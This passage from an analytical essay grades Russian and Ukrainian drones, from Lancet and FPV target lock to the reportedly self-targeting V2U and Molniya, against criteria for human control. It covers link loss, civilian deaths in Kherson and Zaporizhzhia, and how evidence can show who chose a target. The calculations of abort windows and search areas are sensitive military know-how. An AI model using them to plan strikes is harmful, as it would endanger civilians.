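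The Lancet's Russian crews might think its grade for *understanding of the weapon* is too harsh. According to RIA Novosti, ZALA's training centre digitised a map of the whole of Ukraine to train them. Crews with hundreds of flights probably know how the Lancet behaves when flown by hand. Neither their training material nor any test results are public, so it is unclear whether they also learn when the target lock is likely to slip.

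*Knowledge of the scene* is good while the video lasts, especially with a scout drone overhead. Bode and Watts mention videos in which soldiers run from a position seconds before impact, apparently because they saw or heard the Lancet coming. An operator with a live picture can see people moving into or out of the way. After the link is lost, the operator has only the earlier view and whatever the scout drone still shows. In the claimed mode, an operator might watch the whole search on video or see nothing.

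For *limits on area and time*, the crew's instructions and the battery set the known limits in an operator-confirmed attack. The battery is a very loose limit for a drone that searches. A range of 40 kilometres covers this much ground around the launch point:

$$\pi \times 40^2 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ km}^2$$

One Lancet could search only a small part of that area in 40 minutes, but without a tighter boundary its user would not know which part. Fortune's description includes a preset area. If the user draws it and the drone reliably stays inside, the grade for the claimed mode could rise to "met".

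*Limits on target type* are "not met" in an operator-confirmed attack because, according to RIA Novosti, Russian forces use the Lancet against people as well as equipment. This matters less when an operator inspects each target and can refuse to attack, but it would matter a great deal in the claimed mode. The vehicle names on the 2024 display suggest that the software can identify some types of vehicle, but outsiders don't know whether it also recognises people or which types of target it may attack unprompted.

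*Ability to abort* is "partly met" because an operator flying the Lancet by hand can presumably turn it away. The grade is no higher because the Lancet-3's entry, unlike most entries in the catalogue, lists no function for calling off an attack, and it is unclear whether an operator can cancel a lock in the last seconds. If the drone loses its link, it might continue to the target, circle or destroy itself.

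On *accountability*, the screen videos show that Russian crews record at least some attacks, and the wreckage identifies the manufacturer, but neither identifies the commander or the operator. In the claimed mode nobody marks a target, so a useful log would have to record who set the search area and the list of permitted targets, and which software version was on board.

Ukrainian engineers could answer several of these questions if they could read the memory of an intact Lancet. They could look for a list of target types, the instructions for link loss and a mode that attacks without confirmation. They would still need mission logs or testimony from captured operators to learn how often Russian crews switch such a mode on.

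## How does an FPV drone with target lock measure up?

Much more is public about Ukrainian guidance modules than about the Lancet, because their makers and pilots talk to reporters. The grades below cover the standard Ukrainian case, in which a pilot marks one object in the camera image and the drone finishes the attack. A Russian drone with the same function would probably get more "not knowable" grades.

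| Criterion | While the link works | After link loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice of target | Met | Met |
| Understanding of the weapon | Partly met | Partly met |
| Knowledge of the scene | Met | Partly met |
| Limits on area and time | Partly met | Partly met |
| Limits on target type | Not met | Not met |
| Ability to abort | Met, if the module has a cancel function | Not met |
| Accountability | Partly met | Partly met |

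*Human choice of target* is met because the pilot marks a particular object before the drone starts its attack. In the clip that Russian forces intercepted, the display changed to "Attacking" only after the pilot confirmed. Zhluktenko, now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that humans remain significantly involved in every system in use, especially in choosing the target, according to El HuffPost. If the software proposes a target and the pilot confirms it after a glance, the grade drops to "partly met".

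On *understanding of the weapon*, crews know from experience that fog, distance and clutter interfere with target lock. They have little other information, because no independent tests of the modules seem to be public. They also have the least experience with the phase after link loss, when they rely most on the software.

The rating of "met" for *knowledge of the scene* assumes that the pilot has a clear picture or a scout drone overhead. If the pilot can see only a lorry five pixels long through heavy static, "partly met" would be fairer. Once the link is lost, the pilot's knowledge of the scene starts to go out of date.

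A locked drone comes close to a grade of "met" for *limits on area and time*. It heads for one object and usually reaches it in under a minute. But no published account describes a timer or boundary that ends the attack, and some drones circle back for another attempt after a miss, as the Bumblebees did at Fort Benning.

The drone does not meet the criterion of *limits on target type* at all. The tracker follows whatever the pilot marks, and both armies use FPV drones against soldiers, so neither software nor orders exclude people. The failure is less serious than it sounds, because the ICRC proposed such limits for weapons that choose their own targets. A drone flown entirely by hand would also fail.

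As for *accountability*, most Ukrainian drone units submit strike video to earn credit for equipment, so an investigator with access could usually find the unit and perhaps the pilot. But the drone's own video stops when the link is lost, and it's unclear whether anyone records which software version was on board.

### The abort criterion in numbers

Makers say pilots can change their minds after the lock. With a module from the Ukrainian developer Dwarf Engineering, the pilot can move the mark during the attack or cancel it at the last moment, Mezha reports. United24 Media lists a similar abort option for Last Mile, a module from TAF Drones. The New York Times reporter at NORDA Dynamics' test also saw this happen, as a pilot repeatedly took back control just before impact.

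All of this needs a working link. Without one, the pilot can do nothing but wait, and the length of the wait depends on the drone's speed *v* and its distance *d* from the target when the link fails:

$$t = \frac{d}{v} \qquad\qquad s = 1.4\,t$$

Here *t* is the time to impact in seconds, and *s* is the distance in metres a person walks in that time at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second. The table assumes the worst case, in which the link fails at the moment of lock.

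| Lock distance | Time to impact at 20 m/s | Time to impact at 60 to 100 km/h | Distance a person walks (drone at 20 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 25 s | 30 to 18 s | 35 m |
| 1 km | 50 s | 60 to 36 s | 70 m |
| 2 km | 100 s | 120 to 72 s | 140 m |

The assumed speed of 20 metres per second is 72 km/h. One of Molloy's interviewees gave 60 km/h for an attacking drone, and *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that short-range drones can reach 100 km/h or more. So 20 metres per second is a reasonable middle value. A faster drone shortens the wait in proportion.

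Suppose a pilot locks onto a lorry in a village street from 500 metres, sees nobody within 30 metres of it, and then loses the link. The drone arrives 25 seconds after the pilot's check, which is long enough for a woman who steps out of a house 35 metres away to walk to the lorry. If the pilot had locked on from two kilometres, she could have started 140 metres away, round a corner where no camera had seen her.

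The pilot therefore has to clear a larger area than the explosion will cover. If fragments are dangerous within 10 metres (an assumption, since warheads vary), anyone on foot within 10 + *s* metres of the target could walk into danger:

- At 500 metres, the radius is 45 metres, and the circle covers slightly less than a football pitch.
- At one kilometre, it is 80 metres, or nearly three pitches.
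- At two kilometres, it is 150 metres, or about ten pitches.

Vehicles make this hopeless on a road in use. A bus at 50 km/h travels about 350 metres in 25 seconds.

These are upper limits, and the usual figures are probably lower. If the pilot keeps the picture until the drone enters the range of a portable jammer, 200 to 300 metres from the target, only 10 to 15 seconds pass before impact, and a pedestrian covers 14 to 21 metres. In that case, it makes no difference whether the pilot locked on at 500 metres or at two kilometres. Locking on from far away does harm when hills or a stronger jammer cut the link early, which is also when crews have most reason to do it.

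The two-kilometre case is also rare against ground targets so far. Dwarf Engineering gives 400 to 800 metres as its maximum. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* reports up to two kilometres, but for a drone that hunts other drones in the air, where passers-by are not a concern. TAF gives 150 metres for moving ground targets, according to Militarnyi's *Mass Production of Last Mile Drone Homing Modules Will Be Launched*. That leaves a wait of 7.5 seconds, but 150 metres is well inside the range of a portable jammer, so a crew attacking a moving, protected vehicle might never get the lock.

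Even with a working link, the pilot has to notice the woman. With the illustrative 720-pixel camera used earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 612/*d* pixels high at a distance of *d* metres, which is just over one pixel at 500 metres. If the pilot needs ten pixels to recognise a person, she becomes recognisable at about 60 metres, three seconds before impact. With the signal delays of two to three seconds that CSIS reported, the command to turn away would arrive too late. A pilot with a cheap camera can therefore be fully able to abort the strike but see no reason to do so until the last moment. A scout drone with a better camera helps a lot if someone is watching its video and can talk to the pilot.

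### A person chose, and the software steers

Defenders of target lock can accept all these numbers and still deny that they matter. Pieced together from what pilots, analysts and US policy say, their argument runs like this:

1. A person chose the object.
2. The software only steers the drone towards it.
3. Fire-and-forget missiles do the same, and armies have long accepted them.
4. So a drone with target lock is under no less human control than weapons already in use.

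A person does choose the object in the standard case, but can choose poorly. The pilot in the intercepted clip took at most six seconds between the prompt and the lock. At long range, the same pilot might have been choosing a smudge. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian software system, finds up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera feeds, and that tired analysts may end up approving its suggestions without being able to check them. Those analysts review lists of targets at a headquarters, which is a different job from flying an FPV drone, but a pilot who flies sortie after sortie with labelled boxes on the screen is in a similar position.

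The defenders reply that the seconds on the screen come at the end of a longer decision, in which a commander has approved the attack and a scout drone may have watched the lorry for an hour. This is a good reply for a planned strike but a weaker one for crews on "free hunt" along a road, who may find, judge and mark a vehicle within one flight. *The Cipher Brief* piece suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. A unit whose modules propose targets could calculate its rate by logging how often pilots refuse.

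The claim that the software only steers is weaker. It holds when nothing else in the picture looks like the marked lorry, but when the lorry passes behind another one, the tracker determines which of the two the drone will hit. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote in June that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently and still relied on people. That limitation means a drone also can't detect when it has switched from the pilot's lorry to someone else's, so it does not prove that the drone makes no targeting decisions, as a defender of the claim might argue.

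Defenders can answer that drift is a malfunction and that all guided weapons malfunction, as when decoys fool missile seekers. That is a fair point, but its strength depends on the wrong-target rate, which nobody has published. TAF's claim of accuracy to within one metre is for a static target.

US policy classes both FPV drones with target lock and homing missiles as semi-autonomous weapons. In an essay for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security, Federico Borsari points out that homing munitions have been in service for years. His example is the AGM-88, an American missile that Ukraine uses, which detects a radar's emissions and flies to their source. He considers such weapons predictable because designers build them to strike a very specific, predefined set of targets.

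That explanation doesn't apply to a camera tracker. A bus doesn't give off the signals of an air defence radar, but to a camera it can look a lot like a lorry. The drone is closer to an anti-tank missile with an imaging seeker, which the gunner locks onto a vehicle before firing and cannot recall. The drone does better in some respects, because its pilot has usually flown much closer before deciding, its warhead is small, and the pilot can cancel the attack for as long as the link lasts.

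The drone is far slower, though. If the missile averages 150 metres per second, it covers two kilometres in 13 seconds, during which a pedestrian walks 19 metres. The drone takes 100 seconds, and the pedestrian walks 140. Armies also normally test a missile's seeker against clutter, decoys and bad weather before they buy thousands, whereas crews may be the first people outside the company to try a new module in those conditions. And a missile costs many times as much as a cheap drone with a $100 module, so hardly anyone would fire one at a motorcycle. Missiles earned their acceptance with short flights, tested seekers and mostly armoured targets. (Nor, as Bode and Watts warned, is acceptance proof of adequate control.)

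The conclusion therefore holds for the choice of target but goes too far for the other criteria. A drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon under either the US or the ICRC definition, contrary to what some critics say. But the pilot's knowledge of the scene has longer to go out of date than a missile gunner's, and the pilot probably understands the seeker less well.

Borsari also argues that taking the human out of the loop may not matter if the weapon works from the same information, parameters and firm rules as the operator would, and cannot override them. This could still support the conclusion, but a tracker has only its patch of pixels, not the pilot's information. That difference has no effect unless something changes on the road, in which case the drone fails Borsari's condition.

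He also quotes the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who holds that "any moral difference arises from empirical fact about what works better", judged by safety and collateral damage. On that view, the 25 seconds are not in themselves an objection, and a drone that never needed calling off would be better than one whose pilot often called it off too late. This is a serious position and may be right, but testing it requires comparing bystander casualties with and without the lock, and the records needed are either secret or missing. Defenders can fairly say that drone crews film more of their attacks than any gun crew ever has. But the footage stops when the link is lost unless a scout drone keeps filming, so it is least complete for the attacks in dispute.

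### What else the crew could use

A crew in a jammed sector has no option that gives it perfect control. If it has no fibre-optic drones, its alternatives to target lock may be using ordinary FPV drones, requesting artillery fire, or not attacking.

When jamming cuts the link to an ordinary FPV drone, the drone comes down at a spot nobody chose. According to Reuters, jamming has made countless drones fall short of their targets. A drone flying at 20 metres per second at a height of 50 metres takes about 3.2 seconds to fall and lands up to 64 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. An uncontrolled fall is fairly safe for civilians in open country, but in a village it is a matter of chance whether the armed warhead lands near them.

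There are also many more of these crashes than a comparison of single drones suggests. With a success rate of *p*, a crew has (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for every hit:

$$\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 5.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.33$$

If the midpoints of CSIS's interview-based estimates are right, target lock cuts the number of failed drones per hit by a factor of 17. Those estimates may well be too generous, but even doubling the hit rate from 15 to 30 percent would reduce failures per hit from 5.7 to 2.3. Some failed drones leave live explosives behind. In May 2025 alone, UN monitors documented two cases in which drone remains exploded as civilians inspected or tried to remove them. One explosion killed a man in the Kherson region, and the other injured a father and daughter in Dnipropetrovsk.

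Target lock increases the risk to bystanders near the target, though. A hand-flown drone that loses its link at 500 metres will probably never reach the lorry, so someone who has just walked up to the lorry is probably safe. With target lock, the drone can still reach the lorry and put that person at risk. The lock therefore moves some of the risk from people along the flight path to people near the target. If the pilot chose a military target well, there should be fewer civilians near it than along the flight path.

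A crew can't abort an artillery shell after firing it. A shell fired over 20 kilometres is in the air for about a minute, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 84 metres, and it carries several times as much explosive as an FPV drone. Unless it is guided, it doesn't correct its course towards the target. A crew that uses one drone with target lock instead of a dozen shells very likely spares people nearby.

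Drones may do more than replace shells, because a cheap, accurate weapon also makes it worth attacking targets that no commander would spend shells on, such as a single car. *Deadly Drones* concluded in 2025 that better targeting had made short-range drones more precise but that these advances "have not increased civilian protection". In some months, the drones caused more civilian casualties than missiles, artillery or aerial bombs.

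The monitors found that about two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, whereas men generally make up 50 to 55 percent of casualties from other weapons in the Kherson region. Shells and bombs don't select individuals, so the monitors suspect that drone operators may be assuming that a man is a soldier. Men may also spend more time on the roads and outdoors, where drones strike. If the monitors are right, though, the human choice of target is itself a source of error, and target lock would still guide the drone to the wrongly chosen person.

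### Full control and unlawful attacks in Kherson

The best-documented drone attacks on civilians in the war took place on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro in the Kherson region, and the operators had live video and working controls. Between February 2022 and April 2025, UN monitors verified that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 across Ukraine. Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89 percent of these casualties. Of the casualties from those attacks, 62 percent were in the Kherson region.

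The monitors counted at least 237 drone attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses. They also reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian drones over Kherson. Operators scanned wide areas, then homed in on moving cars plainly visible on the screen, and in some cases they seemed to pick the first vehicle that moved. In October 2024, a 68-year-old man near Antonivka got out of his car because a drone was following it. He pulled at his grey hair to show that he was old, then raised his hands to show that he was unarmed, but the operator dropped a munition on him.

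The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a separate UN body set up by the Human Rights Council, examined over 300 videos, worked out where 124 of them were filmed, and interviewed 91 people. *They are hunting us* (2025), its report, concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of attacking civilians, and murder as a crime against humanity. Telegram channels linked to the units had declared a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target. In October 2025, the Commission extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres of the river in three regions and added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands from their homes.

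The Commission could not reach a conclusion on Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, because it had no access to occupied territory and Russia did not answer its questions. The monitors did verify that short-range drones had killed 61 civilians and injured 282 there. In the cases they reviewed, drones had attacked cars and buses with no sign of military use. Both governments deny targeting civilians.

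The Commission found that these weapons were mostly modified commercial quadcopters that drop explosives, with only occasional suicide drones. *Deadly Drones*, which covers the whole country, attributes most of the attacks that harmed civilians to FPV drones, though it seems to use the term loosely. Whether a drone drops explosives or crashes into its target makes little difference to human control, because in either case the operator could look, wait and fly the drone away.

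Such an attack meets the seven criteria better than a strike with target lock does, because a person chose the target, saw it clearly until the end and could have stopped the attack at any time. The criteria measure whether a person could control the weapon, not whether that person obeyed the law, so an attack can score highly on the first six even when the operator deliberately kills a cyclist.

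Defenders of target lock can fairly conclude that the software is not the main danger to civilians on the Dnipro. The harm there has depended on orders and intentions, and it fell and rose again without requiring any change to the drones. In October 2026, during a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, only from mines, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). By 5 November the toll was climbing again, as the headline of The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) shows.

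Kherson is not evidence that target lock is harmless. The danger the lock adds is an accident after link loss, and the UN counts can't be used to measure it because they don't separate drones with a lock from hand-flown ones, or accidents from deliberate attacks. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across Ukraine in October 2026. It is unknown how many of them, if any, were hit by a drone whose pilot had marked something else.

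Full manual control also produced evidence of intent that target lock may take away. The Commission could establish intent because the operators' video showed what they saw up to the moment of the strike. In its October 2025 report, the Commission wrote that the live cameras left no doubt about the perpetrators' knowledge and intent. It had also identified drone units, operators and commanders. Ukrainian prosecutors have opened 5,303 cases over drone attacks on civilian infrastructure in the Kherson region, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders increasingly use short-range drones against civilians, 127 killed in Kherson alone* (2026), and similar video could be important evidence in many of them.

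If the link drops after target lock, a pilot accused of killing a civilian can say, sometimes truthfully, that the tracker slipped off the target or that the victim walked into view afterwards. A ground recording of the last frames before the link dropped, with the pilot's mark visible, would show an investigator what the pilot had chosen and who was already there.

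## Which drones are reported to choose their own targets?

Target lock follows an object that a person marked. Several reports from the war describe drones that, after launch or after losing the link, find and attack an object that matches a target profile but that no person picked. The Lancet's claimed autonomous mode would work this way if it exists.

Headlines don't reliably show which kind of drone a story is about. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026) describes a system that automates 95 percent of an interception, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister. Its targets are Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The operator watches the targets move, selects one and gives the command to strike. The interceptor then flies out, recognises the Shahed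 and locks on. The system is still following a target rather than choosing one, because a person selected the Shahed before the interceptor locked on.

The cases are harder when a person chooses a place and the drone chooses an object there. It helps to ask how much the crew had decided by the time it could no longer reach the drone, because the software has to decide the rest. The crew might have chosen one vehicle, one building complex, a type of target along a road, or only a direction to fly in.

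### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, south-eastern Ukraine. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The claim that AI guided the drone comes from *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the debris.

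According to these sources, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once there, it was to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which the developers had trained its software to recognise. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap type that looks like a model aeroplane.

Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026) reports that the drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing which types of target it would attack.

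Only part of this has support from outside Ukraine. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode, and photographed the modules. Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. The claims about the code, which matter most, rest only on the word of Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza also points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

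The officials have an obvious interest in publicising Russian autonomous weapons, but their account is specific and more restrained than the headlines, since they say that people chose the station. They also did not invent the story to explain the deaths. Three days before the strike, DSnews (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported a warning from the radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine dates the first tests there to May.

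Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Her statement doesn't mean that the software chose the victims. The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, reports that it failed to get round a building beside the station. It may not have had any target in view when it hit the wall, and a drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall.

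It is also debatable whether this drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the US definition. The software selected a target if each tank was a separate target, but it only refined the aim if the target was the petrol station as a whole. The ICRC's definition is easier to apply because it depends on what triggers the strike, which here would be a match with a stored type of object.

Either way, people made the most harmful decision, which was what kind of target to attack. Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed these test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. Even if the recognition software had worked perfectly, it would have guided the drone into a propane tank with people nearby.

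### V2U and the Shahed-type drones

The V2U, a Russian strike drone, may operate with much less human control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian technicians examined intercepted V2Us and found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The study lists independent target selection and coordinated group flight among the behaviours observed in combat.

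The Institute for the Study of War almost certainly described the same drone in an earlier report, without naming it. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian radio warfare expert observed six Russian drones with wings of different colours, which let them recognise one another. This type of drone carries a three-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres and has a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder, a Jetson module and a drive of more than 100 gigabytes. It reportedly navigates by the terrain below, then detects, classifies and selects a target without a person authorising the strike.

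The missing control link is good evidence against ordinary target lock, because a pilot who receives no picture can't mark a target in it. But observers can't see a drone select a target, so they infer it from where the drone flies and what it hits. The inference is strongest when the target was moving. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, an 80-kilometre flight takes 48 minutes, so a lorry that a scout drone filmed before launch will usually have gone. If V2Us without a link regularly hit moving vehicles, preset coordinates can't explain those hits.

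The V2U is therefore the best candidate for a drone that was built to choose its own targets and has been used repeatedly. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian examinations of wreckage. The two American institutes may be relying on some of the same examiners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The evidence that Shahed-type drones choose their own targets is weaker. Shaheds traditionally fly to coordinates that the crew enters before launch. In June 2025 Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, described a recovered version called the MS001 that carried a thermal camera and a Jetson Orin module, and he claimed it could find and strike targets without outside commands. The hardware is real, but its presence doesn't show how the software uses it, as with the Jetson module in the Lancet.

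According to The Insider, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said on 12 August 2026 that it had found the same module, a Jetson Orin, in Russia's new S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but such experiments don't necessarily mean that any particular one of these weapons selects its own targets.

### Operation Spider's Web

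On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. It said that some of the drones had lost their signal and switched to AI to finish the mission along a planned route. Their warheads then went off on contact with the designated targets.

"Designated" suggests that people had chosen the target beforehand, in which case these drones would be following a target rather than selecting one. In its statement, the SBU did not say how people had chosen it. A pilot might have marked one bomber on the screen before the link failed, or planners might have entered a position on the airfield. The software might also have had to select the target itself by looking for anything shaped like a bomber near the end of the route.

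The difference matters less for human control here than it would on a road. A strategic bomber is large and military by nature. This one was parked, and few civilians go near parked bombers. If the software had picked the next aircraft in the row, the planners would still have got the result they wanted, much as with the radar-hunting weapon over an empty sea.

### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, had described a test near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut about two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew to the front in an autonomous setting called "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all,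 you cannot see the video". He added that the drone will kill everything it sees.

If that is literally true, the crew decided only where the drones would go, and the drones had either no real list of permitted targets or one that covered every person and vehicle.

Nobody had video of the test, so Ukrainian forces sent piloted drones to inspect the area afterwards. They concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck. This is thin evidence, because artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people and destroying vehicles in the area, one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. Attributing the deaths to the ten quadcopters would require showing that the soldiers were alive when the quadcopters arrived and that nothing else had hit them. The published account also leaves out what the rest of the ten drones hit, if anything.

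Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, attributes the claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not officially confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy has something to gain from the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants to change Ukrainian rules prohibiting fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that he is building an interceptor battery of 64 drones. But he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and admitting to such a test could embarrass his government. He probably did take part in some test of this kind, but it is much less certain that it killed anyone.

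Other publications soon dropped the uncertainty. *Line Crossed?* says the manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, though he was the one who made the claim. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The entry is labeled as AI-generated. Like the earlier report, both repeat the manufacturer's claim, so the three are not independent sources.

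After a UN panel reported on the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, many people cited the case as the first autonomous killing. But Federico Borsari writes for CEPA that the panel could not provide evidence that the drone had been in an autonomous mode.

One academic told New Scientist that Ukraine would presumably have repeated the test if it had gone well, so perhaps it showed that keeping people involved works better. That is possible, but the rules or a shortage of suitable drones could also explain why Ukraine didn't repeat it. Ukraine remains interested in such drones. According to Meduza, Fedorov said in July 2026, after leaving office, that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks.

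These cases don't add up to a battlefield run by drones that choose their own targets. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that this has not happened yet, but she considers hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within the next few years.

### What wreckage, video and testimony can prove

A clip of a drone flying along a road, turning towards a lorry and hitting it may not show whether a pilot or software chose the lorry. Once a tracker has its object, it steers the drone the same way whether a pilot marked the lorry and then lost the link or software picked it out from everything else on the road. Even the box on the screen may look the same.

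Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Let *S* be the hypothesis that software selected the target, *L* the hypothesis that a person marked it, and *E* the footage:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid L)}$$

If the footage is equally likely under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An investigator who thought target lock ten times as likely as the alternative before watching the clip should still think so after watching it and any number of similar clips.

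To judge which explanation is more likely, investigators need evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not. Besides target lock and independent selection, other possible explanations are that the crew entered coordinates or loaded a picture of one particular building for the drone to find.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna or cable | No pilot marked the target during the flight | Whether the drone followed preset coordinates, a stored picture or its own recognition software |
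| A Jetson or similar computer | The drone could run recognition software | Whether it did, and whether the software was for navigation or for attack |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite signals | How it chose what to hit |
| Code with a list of target types | The software could recognise those types | Whether that mode was on, and whether it needed a person's approval |
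| Video from outside the drone | What the drone did and what it hit | Who or what chose the target |
| The operator's screen recording | Whether the pilot marked or confirmed something | What happened after the picture was lost |
| Testimony from the crew or maker | What people intended and which mode they believe they used | Whether the drone behaved as they believe |

If a drone has no antenna, a pilot cannot have locked its target in flight. But according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the missing antenna alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because it could have been flying a programmed route. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed object, so coordinates would have been enough to guide a drone to it. The code is therefore the only evidence that the drone was looking for tanks.

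Ukrainian investigators could strengthen the case considerably by testing an intact, unencrypted module they have already recovered. They could connect a camera to it, show the camera pictures of propane tanks, fuel pumps and parked cars, and record which pictures produce steering commands. If outside engineers watched, the claim would no longer depend on trusting Ukrainian officials. The test would show how the software responds to such pictures, but not which settings the fatal drone had on 6 July.

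A mission log would show whether the operator or the software chose the target, provided it recorded the time of the operator's last command and the time the tracker acquired its object. If the tracker acquired the object after the last command, and nobody had loaded a picture of it beforehand, the software made the choice. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did not explode, so any logs they kept may have survived.

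Mako warns that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Investigators of such an attack would lack the kind of operator footage that established intent in Kherson.

### Which grades change

The table below compares two of the reported cases with a drone that uses target lock after losing its link. The comparison depends on the Ukrainian descriptions of both Russian drones being accurate.

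| Criterion | Target lock after link loss | V2U | Zaporizhzhia Molniya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice of target | Met | Not met | Not met for the tank, though a person chose the station |
| Understanding of the weapon | Partly met | Not knowable | Not knowable |
| Knowledge of the scene | Partly met | Not met, unless a scout drone is watching | Not met, unless a scout drone is watching |
| Limits on area and time | Partly met | Not knowable | Partly met |
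| Limits on target type | Not met | Not knowable | Not met |
| Ability to abort | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Accountability | Partly met | Not knowable | Not knowable |

When a drone chooses its own target, *human choice of target* changes from "met" to "not met" by definition. *Knowledge of the scene* does too. A pilot who marks a lorry has at least seen the road around it, but someone who sends a drone to look for lorries doesn't know which one it will attack, and so can't have looked at what is next to it.

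*Ability to abort* keeps the same grade for both kinds of drone, because nobody can call either back once the link is gone. But a V2U has no operator from launch, whereas a pilot using target lock is usually without control for less than a minute.

*Limits on target type* hardly mattered for target lock, since the pilot could refuse to mark a civilian. When a drone selects its own target, the list of target types replaces the pilot's judgement. A drone that reliably attacked only tanks would do better on this criterion than any FPV drone in use. The Molniya's reported list, however, made civilian propane tanks into targets.

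*Limits on area and time* also become more important, and the Molniya may meet this criterion fairly well. It was directed to attack one station and not to roam the city, although it missed.

*Understanding of the weapon* becomes harder because the crew has to know how the software classifies objects as well as how it tracks them. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. If so, the crew would also need to know how well training on a simulated petrol station prepares the software for a real one with people in it.

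When a drone chooses its own target, no person marked that target for an investigator to hold accountable. The closest equivalents are the person who approved the list of target types and the person who chose the area, and one of them may work for a company far from the front.

### A search that starts when the link fails

A drone can switch from following a target its operator chose to selecting its own during a single flight. Suppose a crew sends a drone to a stretch of road to attack a military lorry. Normally, the software puts boxes around possible targets, and the operator confirms one before the drone attacks. On this flight, jamming cuts the link before the operator confirms a target. The drone has five minutes of battery left, and its designers programmed it to keep searching.

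Until the link fails, the grades are close to those of an FPV drone with a working link. The operator chooses the target, sees the road and can call off the attack. When the link fails, all three criteria become "not met", although the aircraft, software and orders have not changed. The grade for *limits on area and time* also drops unless the crew has set a boundary that the drone enforces.

At 20 metres per second, the drone covers another six kilometres before its battery runs out. If it recognises vehicles up to 300 metres away on either side, the range CSIS gave for earlier software, it searches about 3.6 square kilometres. That is more than 500 times the area of the 45-metre circle that a pilot must check for pedestrians when locking on from 500 metres.

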